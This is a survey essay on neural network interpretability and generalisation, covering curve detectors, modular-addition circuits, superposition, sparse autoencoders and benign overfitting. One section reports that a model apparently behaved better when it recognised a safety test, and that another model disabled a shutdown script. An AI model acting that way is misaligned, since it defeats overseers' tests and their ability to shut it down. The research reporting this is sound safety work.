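In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analysed the internals of InceptionV1, an image recogniser trained on ImageNet. They argue that a network's basic parts are features, which are directions in a layer's activity that represent some property of the input. A direction is a weighted combination of units, or in the simplest case a single unit. The weights connect features into circuits, which carry out identifiable computations. They also argue that people can understand both features and circuits in detail, and that similar ones form in different networks, which they call universality. They present these claims as deliberately speculative.

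Their most thorough example is a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each to a different orientation. Some of the evidence is the units' tuning to orientation. Photographs that strongly activated one of these units contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the unit gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family began to respond. But some transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor were tuned to the brightness of a pixel even though they had no direct role in setting it.

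Olah and colleagues therefore also examined the connections between units. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, and these weights lie along a curve. It receives negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Later units that use its output respond to circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

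A larger circuit recognises dogs' heads. It processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the two in units that respond to either. A cruder network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

These findings cover a tiny part of one network. Olah and colleagues did not know what many of the smaller weights into the curve detectors were for. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet and several other image recognisers, but they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Their claims about circuits are at least easy to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

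### Why a network should contain an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a general reason to expect such findings. The world is structured, in the sense that a short description can often reproduce a long series of observations, as the equation of a pendulum reproduces its positions. Training data has some of this structure. A network can predict new cases only to the extent that it has learned this structure, which it must then store somewhere in its weights and activity. The steps the network takes to compute an answer are therefore an explanation of that answer, which researchers can try to extract.

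On this view, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output. A calculator that adds column by column gives the same answers as one that looks up each sum in a table, but an explanation that involves carrying digits is true only of the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match those of the network.

They also adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the network perform worse, and inserting it where it doesn't belong must cause a predictable error. If a readable variable is only a by-product of fitting, as Hasson and colleagues think, it could meet the first condition but should fail the other two.

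The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that networks contain structure to the claim that people can read it. Hasson and colleagues could accept the first claim, agreeing that a network absorbs the structure of its data, and still deny the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this gap. They allow that a network might depend on "alien concepts" that no translation could make clear to people, and they call the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant Explanatory Optimism. They say that interpretability research needs some version of this conjecture, but offer no argument that it is true. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers commentary, complain that the whole field merely assumes AI reasoning follows steps a person could grasp. Experiments are needed to test that assumption.

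### A network that learned modular addition

The most complete success so far concerns addition on a clock face, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the design behind current language models, to add modulo 113. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 further units. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes next to 6.

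There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network had more than 50 weights for every training example, so it was heavily over-parameterised. It soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on the test pairs, as an overfitted network would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

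Grokking depended on regularisation, in this case weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Without weight decay or a substitute, the network never generalised. With enough training data, performance on the training and test pairs improved together, with no delay.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. With a modulus of 7, for example, the numbers sit 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

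The network does not store angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle, and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, then

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B.

For 5 and 4, the first line gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer c, with angle C, the score

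cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens only when C is in the same position as A + B, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

With a single circle, however, the correct answer leads by only a small margin. Modulo 113, its neighbours score 0.998, so a slight error could put one of them ahead. The network therefore uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each number is k steps from the one before it, so different numbers become neighbours. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

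| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

For a modulus of 113 there are 56 different frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

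### Does the network really use the procedure?

A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula involving a single frequency. Replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so what the formula left out was mostly noise. Blocking the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies made the network perform worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers.

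The rotation procedure passed this test, which is the kind the by-product argument requires. The training data contained only pairs of symbols and their answers, with no sines, unlike the data for Hasson and colleagues' sine-wave network. The sines and cosines appeared during training.

Knowing the procedure also let Nanda and colleagues trace how it formed during training. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. The rotation procedure then grew steadily until pass 9,400, although accuracy on the test pairs hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the procedure. Someone who watched only the test scores would have concluded that the network learned to add during this last stage.

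The example only partly answers the direct-fit view. All the numbers from 0 to 112 presumably appeared in training, and the task has no others, so the experiment can't show whether the network would extrapolate. Addition also has a short description, so Lillicrap and Kording would expect a network that learned it to be compressible. The example does refute the stronger idea that over-parameterised networks trained by gradient descent never acquire readable rules. Nanda and colleagues add that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measurements apply only to this task.

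### Different procedures in similar networks

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that modest changes to a small network's architecture can lead it to add by taking the midpoint between two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The direction of the midpoint is halfway between the two angles, so doubling it gives the angle of the sum. If the two points lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is a weak signal, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Both kinds of network give the right answers, so researchers can tell the two methods apart only by examining the networks' internals.

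*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. It found mixed evidence for universality. All the networks used procedures from one family, but each used an arbitrary selection of them. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found similar wave patterns in networks that add four numbers, and less pronounced grokking as the number of inputs increased.

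Reverse engineering at first seemed to fail on multiplication. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks which multiply modulo a prime show a different pattern from those that add, and expected exact analysis to be hard because not every operation has a known formula. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the frequencies used in the analysis, which suited addition but not multiplication. With frequencies that suit multiplication, the analysis shows that the network turns multiplication into addition and then uses a circle, as the addition networks do.

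The network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* multiplies modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition, as logarithm tables do. The same method works modulo 7, where the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

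This result supports both sides. A network that seemed messy contained a tidy procedure, but the researchers needed the right mathematics to recognise it, just as Jonas and Kording needed to know about adders. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a network should do to recognise a dog or continue a paragraph.

### Superposition: why single units mislead

Defenders of reverse engineering agree with their critics that single units are often the wrong parts to study. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. If a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 different connections. They also saw how such units arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cars, with wheels below and windows above, but the next layer has no such unit and spreads the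 car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves space. Suppose a layer has only two units but the network needs three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the activity of unit 1 and the second is that of unit 2. A later unit measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If only feature 2 is present, the measurements for the three features are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. If the later units output zero whenever their sum is negative, these become 0, 1 and 0, and the network recovers the feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are present together, each comes out at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel and all three measurements are zero. The scheme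 works well only for features that seldom occur together, such as a car and a dog in the same part of a photograph.

A researcher who recorded only unit 1 would see the same activity, −0.5, for features 2 and 3, and would conclude that the unit is tuned to something they share, though they may have nothing in common. Two units leave little room for extra features, but a layer with thousands of units has an enormous number of directions that hardly interfere with one another. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes superposition as the problem the field must solve before it can attempt anything larger.

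### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list,

activity ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …,

where the d's are the directions and the f's say how strongly each is present. A common training objective is

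loss = squared error of the reconstruction + penalty × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The penalty keeps most of the f's at zero for any one input. Given enough examples from the two-unit layer above, the sparsest description uses the three original directions, because each example then needs only one of them. Jonas and Kording used matrix factorisation to describe thousands of the microprocessor's transistors with six patterns. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, usually has many more directions than the layer has units.

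Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction and try to name it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that by the middle of 2024 they were doing this in models with billions of parameters. The same review lists several persistent faults: some directions never activate, others duplicate each other or split one concept between them, and a second training run from a different random start may give a different list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method also assumes what it is meant to find, namely features that are straight directions and rarely active. A sparse autoencoder will return a list of directions even if the network stores something in another way.

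### Tracing one answer in a large model

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a method for tracing how a language model's features affect one another, which a list of features does not explain. The researchers trained sparse features to predict the output of the units in each layer, so that the features could stand in for the units. For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of these contributions from prompt to answer.

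In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". So the model was using the state as an intermediate step, and the features met Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that inserting a property should cause a predictable error. The graph also showed a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a two-step procedure with something like a memorised association.

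Lindsey and his co-authors report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs show which information an attention head moved but don't fully explain why the head attended to one word rather than another. The connections between features are also noisy when averaged over all inputs, so researchers must draw a new graph for every prompt. An attribution graph is therefore closer to a description of what the model did on one prompt than to a procedure that covers a whole class of inputs.

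### Training networks that are easier to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that when stand-in features replace a model's own units, the resulting circuit may partly reflect the stand-ins. They tried to make the network itself readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This left each unit with few connections, which discouraged the spreading of a feature over many units.

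They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the network to the smallest circuit that could still perform it, fixing the removed parts at their average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal skill. The sparse models' circuits were also necessary, since deleting them while leaving the rest of the network intact ruined performance.

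One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has nine connections. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

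The circuit for closing lists is more revealing because it follows a readable but flawed rule. The model must write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list within a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. A simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, while a nested list with two in 40 averages 0.05, so the nested list looks shallower. From this rule, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also caused errors by putting stray brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced, made the same mistake with long lists.

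Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be efficient enough to replace the most advanced models. The team traced three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find without knowing the task.

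Sparse models might still help explain ordinary ones. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two models' activities. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues also concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is Lillicrap and Kording's position.

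*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this work to single weights, testing whether one can state what each weight is for. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models used for comparison, which included Pythia-70m, a small language model.

### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

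In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular addition procedure, presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where it said it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Features in superposition across several layers remained hard to separate. Sparse autoencoders left reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made the results harder to interpret. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, so a single pass through the network explained less of what they did.

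The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted judging them by reconstruction error instead of by performance on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false. But sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

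Google DeepMind's main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. In a safety test, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction for this recognition by comparing the model's activity on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The researchers repaired the test by changing the model's internal activity, although they did not understand most of that activity.

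Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the team clarified in the instructions that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

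Leo Gao of OpenAI defends full reverse engineering in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which leaves the programmer unable to predict when it will break again. He argues that an explanation of why something works is more likely to hold for future systems that differ from today's. He also argues that the field is advancing. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour of a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, whereas the sparse circuits for tasks of similar difficulty use about half a dozen channels and units. Gao acknowledges that this comparison favours the newer work, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model and his team trained new ones to be explained. He also reports that every current method scores zero on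 the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise. His next target is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 language model.

One reader objected to Gao, much as Lillicrap and Kording do, that AI models inherit more detail from the world than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require checking that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This is a good objection to the idea that we can understand a model completely, but Gao's examples don't require that. The account of the bracket circuit left out nearly all of the model and still predicted a new failure.

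The two camps disagree more about what to work on than about the facts. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop. Potts adds that partial findings have already been useful in engineering. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Their discovery led to improvements in a rival type of language model.

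Small models can be hard to interpret too. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remained uninterpreted. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* listed ambitious and pragmatic research among six directions in the field, and described it as unclear whether current methods can handle the most serious failures that ordinary testing misses.

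## Does interpolation explain why large networks generalise?

Hasson and colleagues argue that networks succeed on new inputs by interpolating between training examples, which requires no readable procedure. If this explanation is complete, people who reverse-engineer most networks will find little more than a very good measure of similarity.

### Do new cases lie between old ones?

The strictest version of the claim is based on the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region that contains all the data points and has no dents or holes. For points on paper, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero and colleagues count a prediction as interpolation if the new case falls inside this hull, and as extrapolation otherwise.

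They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of the earlier ones if there are more than

2^(d/2) ÷ d

of them, and outside if there are fewer. With 100 dimensions this comes to about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, for which the formula gives a figure more than 450 digits long, and the collection has 50,000 training pictures.

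The reason, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that in many dimensions nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface. The outer 5 per cent of a disc's radius holds about 10 per cent of its area. In a 100-dimensional ball, the same outer layer holds more than 99 per cent of the volume (1 − 0.95^100). Almost every new point therefore lies near the edge, where it can easily fall outside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the hull is useless as a test once each input has more numbers than there are examples.

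Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, because these do not fill a ball evenly. An image recogniser trained on ImageNet represented each picture as 512 numbers, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Pictures | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95 | 52 | 14 |
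| CIFAR10 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 |

With all 512 numbers, presumably no test picture would fall inside. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current networks always extrapolate and that, since they perform well, the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation does not predict how well a model generalises.

### Can the looser claim still be tested?

Hasson and colleagues rely on nearness in an embedding space, the space of numbers by which a network represents its inputs, and not on the convex hull. A new case can be between two old ones in this sense and still lie outside their hull. For example, suppose the known points on a circle of radius 1 are at 0 and 90 degrees, with coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is the straight line segment joining them. The point at 45 degrees is halfway between them in angle, but its coordinates are about (0.71, 0.71), which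 is not on that segment.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for such hidden curves. He trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR10, then trained a second network to compress the 128 activations of the last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct the activations from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all the test pictures fell inside the hull. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

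Balestriero and colleagues had already warned against evidence of this kind. When they used standard methods to reduce an eight-dimensional cube to two dimensions, many corners seemed to lie among the others, even though every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the few numbers he uses retain what the network needs to make its decision, but compression could still have moved some pictures inside the hull.

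His other result is more useful because it doesn't depend on the hull. When he used 16 numbers, about half of the test pictures fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. Being inside the hull didn't reliably predict whether the network would classify a picture correctly. Distance from the nearest training picture predicted this much better, except in some tests of a network that did badly on CIFAR10 anyway.

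This makes the loose claim testable, since accuracy should fall as new cases get further from the training data. But the test is partly circular when researchers measure distance inside the trained network. Training pushes pictures of the same class together in the last layer, so the network will call a picture a cat if it is placed near the cats there, and learning to place it there is most of the task. A fair test would fix the measure of distance beforehand, or leave a known kind of case out of the training data, as the experiments on the other-race effect did.

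Viewpoint would be a good measure for such a test, since Hasson and colleagues themselves expect a network trained only on frontal faces to fail on profiles. Wilson cites earlier work in which a network was accurate on faces turned by 60 degrees after training only on angles far from 60. A defender of interpolation could reply that the faces were close together in the space the network had learned, but if "close" can mean whatever the network has learned to treat alike, no success could count against interpolation.

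### How an exact fit can predict well

Nearness also doesn't explain why an exact fit to noisy data does so little damage. A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose the correct answer always equals an input A. Another input, B, is a distance between 0 and 10 metres and is irrelevant. Both training examples have A = 10, so both answers should be 10, but someone has recorded them as 11 and 9. B is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. A model with a weight a for A and a weight b for B can fit both records in only one way:

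10a = 11

10a + b = 9

This gives a = 1.1 and b = −2. For a new case with A = 10 and B = 5, the model predicts 11 − 10 = 1, but the correct answer is 10.

Now give each example an extra input that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others, like a scratch on one photograph. With weights c and d for these, the equations become

10a + c = 11

10a + b + d = 9

and have infinitely many solutions. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is a = 1.03, b = −0.63, c = 0.74 and d = −0.63. It predicts 7.1 for the new case. The old solution is still available, with c and d at zero, but its squares add up to 5.2, compared with 2.4 for the new one.

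Adding more such inputs continues the pattern up to a point.

| Weights | Extra inputs per example | Weight on A | Weight on B | Prediction (correct answer 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | none | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.10 | −2.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.03 | −0.63 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.99 | −0.18 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.96 | −0.06 | 9.3 |
| 202 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 6.8 |

The model with one weight cannot fit the wrong records, so it fits their average instead. Every other model reproduces both records exactly. The error on the new case is highest with two weights, which are just enough to fit the data and allow only one way of doing so. With 20 weights, the model is close to the true rule, and the extra weights fit the mistakes in the records.

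### Double descent and benign overfitting

As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as the model nears the size at which it can fit the training data exactly, then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent. Belkin and colleagues found it in neural networks and in older methods, and in large networks the error can end up lower after the second fall than after the first. Wilson traces reports of the effect back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that the second fall disappears for several of the older methods if one counts parameters properly, but they did not examine deep networks.

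Benign overfitting is an exact fit to noisy data that hardly harms prediction. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe such a fit as the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. In the example, the simple part is the weight on A and the spiky part is the weights on the extra inputs.

The fit is benign only under certain conditions, which Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out for linear models in 2020. Roughly, the useful information must lie in a few strong directions, far fewer than there are examples. The remaining directions must be weak and far more numerous than the examples, so that no small group of them dominates. The last row of the table shows what happens when their combined strength is too great. Each example has 100 extra inputs that together are as strong as A, and the fit assigns them about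 a third of the effect that belongs to A. If there are too few weak directions, new cases share them with the training examples and pick up those examples' errors. In the four-weight model, a new case that happened to have the first example's extra input would have 0.74 added to its prediction.

Real networks are not linear, and nobody has shown that they meet the theory's conditions in general. The theory does establish that a model can fit its training data exactly, including wrong answers, and still predict well. Whether it does depends on which of the many exact fits training produces.

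### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Wilson thinks a single principle explains all this. Instead of limiting what a model can express, one can let it express almost anything and give it a mild preference for simple solutions. He illustrates this with a polynomial that pays a penalty for each coefficient, which increases with the power of x:

loss = error on the data + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

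where γ is greater than 1 and w₃, for example, is the coefficient of x³. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial uses a straight line, because anything else costs more. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit the noise. In Wilson's tests, a polynomial of order 15 with this penalty did at least as well as a quadratic on small data sets and as an unpenalised polynomial of order 15 on large ones.

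He also gives a formula that connects simplicity to performance. With 95 per cent probability,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((0.69 × bits + 3) ÷ (2 × examples)),

where "bits" is the length of a compressed description of the trained model, in a code chosen before seeing the data. Suppose a model fits CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures perfectly and compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. The formula then guarantees an error below 24 per cent. A network that has fitted random labels needs about 3.3 bits for each label, 166,000 in total, and the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. So description length separates the two cases in the random-label experiment, which the capacity of the whole class could not do. Wilson cites a real guarantee of this type for CIFAR10, an error of at most 16.6 per cent for a model with millions of parameters.

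The bias towards simple solutions does not seem to depend much on gradient descent. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found some that fit the training data, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He argues that this is because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and increasingly so in larger networks. He concedes that it is still an open question why the bias is stronger in larger networks.

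### Simple in whose terms?

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may be biased towards simple solutions but deny that this explains why those solutions generalise. They know of no theorem that gives a single simple model a guarantee comparable to the one the older theory gives for low-capacity classes. The guarantees Wilson cites are strong only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. They say that calling the bias "Occam's razor" makes it look like an established principle of method.

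They also point out that a model is simple only relative to a way of describing it. In the four-weight example, if B is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, its values become 0 and 100 in the training examples and 500 in the new case. Training still selects the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, but a smaller weight on B now has the same effect, so using B adds less to that sum. As a result, the prediction for the new case drops from 7.1 to 1.4.

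Wilson answers that neural networks' preference for short descriptions suits the world because real data also tend to have short descriptions. He cites evidence that this holds across very different kinds of data, and that even networks designed for images have a useful bias for tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite opposing work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who trace the preference to the usual type of unit and find that it suits images but not tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the missing explanation may have to be found one domain at a time, for example in the statistical regularities of photographs.

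Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that we need an explanation of why the preference suits the data. But Wilson has shown that an exact fit contradicts no theory of learning, and his measure predicts which networks will generalise. In arguing for direct fit, Hasson and colleagues credit generalisation to the world because of the random-label experiment, but that experiment changes only the labels, so it can reveal only the world's contribution. Changing metres to centimetres leaves the world unchanged and alters only what counts as simple for the model, yet the prediction gets much worse.

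### Does regularisation already favour rules?

Direct fit requires regularisation, which might indirectly introduce a preference for rules. Hasson and colleagues allow for regularisation that favours smooth or sparse solutions, but say that it needs no explicit model of the factors behind the data. They are right that a penalty on large weights includes nothing specific to sines or grammar.

But a general preference can select a particular rule. In the example, the sum of squares does not refer to A, yet it moves the model from a poor fit towards "the answer is A" as the extra inputs increase. Weight decay similarly led the modular addition network to replace its memorised answers with a procedure based on rotation. Where a rule incurs a smaller penalty than a list of cases, regularisation will tend to produce the rule, and the contrast between direct fit and ideal fit is much less sharp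 than Hasson and colleagues present it.

How hard a rule is for a network to represent depends on the network's components. The network trained on a sine wave would continue the wave beyond its training range only if the repeating curve were easier to represent than the other curves that fit the training data, and an ordinary network finds it very hard to represent.

### Why the sine network failed

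Engineers call the usual type of unit, which outputs zero if its sum is negative, a ReLU. As a function of one input x, such a unit is flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. Adding several gives a line with several bends. For example,

y = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1) + 2 × max(0, x − 3)

rises from 0 to 1, falls to −1 at x = 3 and then rises again, like a zigzag wave. Since there are no more bends, it goes on rising. At x = 15, where the zigzag would be back at −1, the output is 11. More units and layers add more bends, but the number is always finite, so beyond the last one the output is a straight line.

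In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved that after a simple class of large ReLU networks is trained by gradient descent, the output quickly approaches a straight line in every direction away from the training data. Such networks can therefore extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover enough directions. If Hasson and colleagues' sine network used ReLU units, it could not have continued the wave indefinitely, whatever it had learned between −5 and 5.

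In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), Liu Ziyin and colleagues replaced the ReLU activation function with x + sin²(x), which adds a repeating wave to a steady rise. Networks with this activation function learned waves from a limited range of inputs and continued them beyond that range. They were still trained by gradient descent and still had many more weights than a sine needs.

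Hasson and colleagues cited the "no free lunch" theorem against any general fix of this kind. Periodic units do build in an assumption that would be harmful for data that do not repeat. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. Wilson observes that practitioners have instead moved from separate designs for pictures, speech and text to one design, the transformer, for nearly everything. The sine demonstration is therefore good evidence about one type of unit, but weak evidence about whether fitting by gradient descent can produce a rule that extrapolates.

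### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Pedro Domingos defended a claim close to direct fit in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine keeps its training examples and compares each new case with all of them:

prediction = starting value + a₁ × K(new, example 1) + a₂ × K(new, example 2) + …

K, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and the a's are numbers set in training. The four-weight model above fits this description if the similarity of two inputs is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The new case then has a similarity of 10 × 10 = 100 to the first example and 10 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 105 to the second. With a₁ = 0.735, a₂ = −0.632 and a starting value of zero, the prediction is 73.5 − 66.4 = 7.1, as before.

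Domingos showed that the output of any network can be written in this form if gradient descent takes very small steps. Each step changes the weights to reduce the error on the training examples, which also shifts the output for every other input. Two inputs count as similar if, summed over the whole of training, the changes that affect one also affect the other. He concluded that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and use it directly for prediction.

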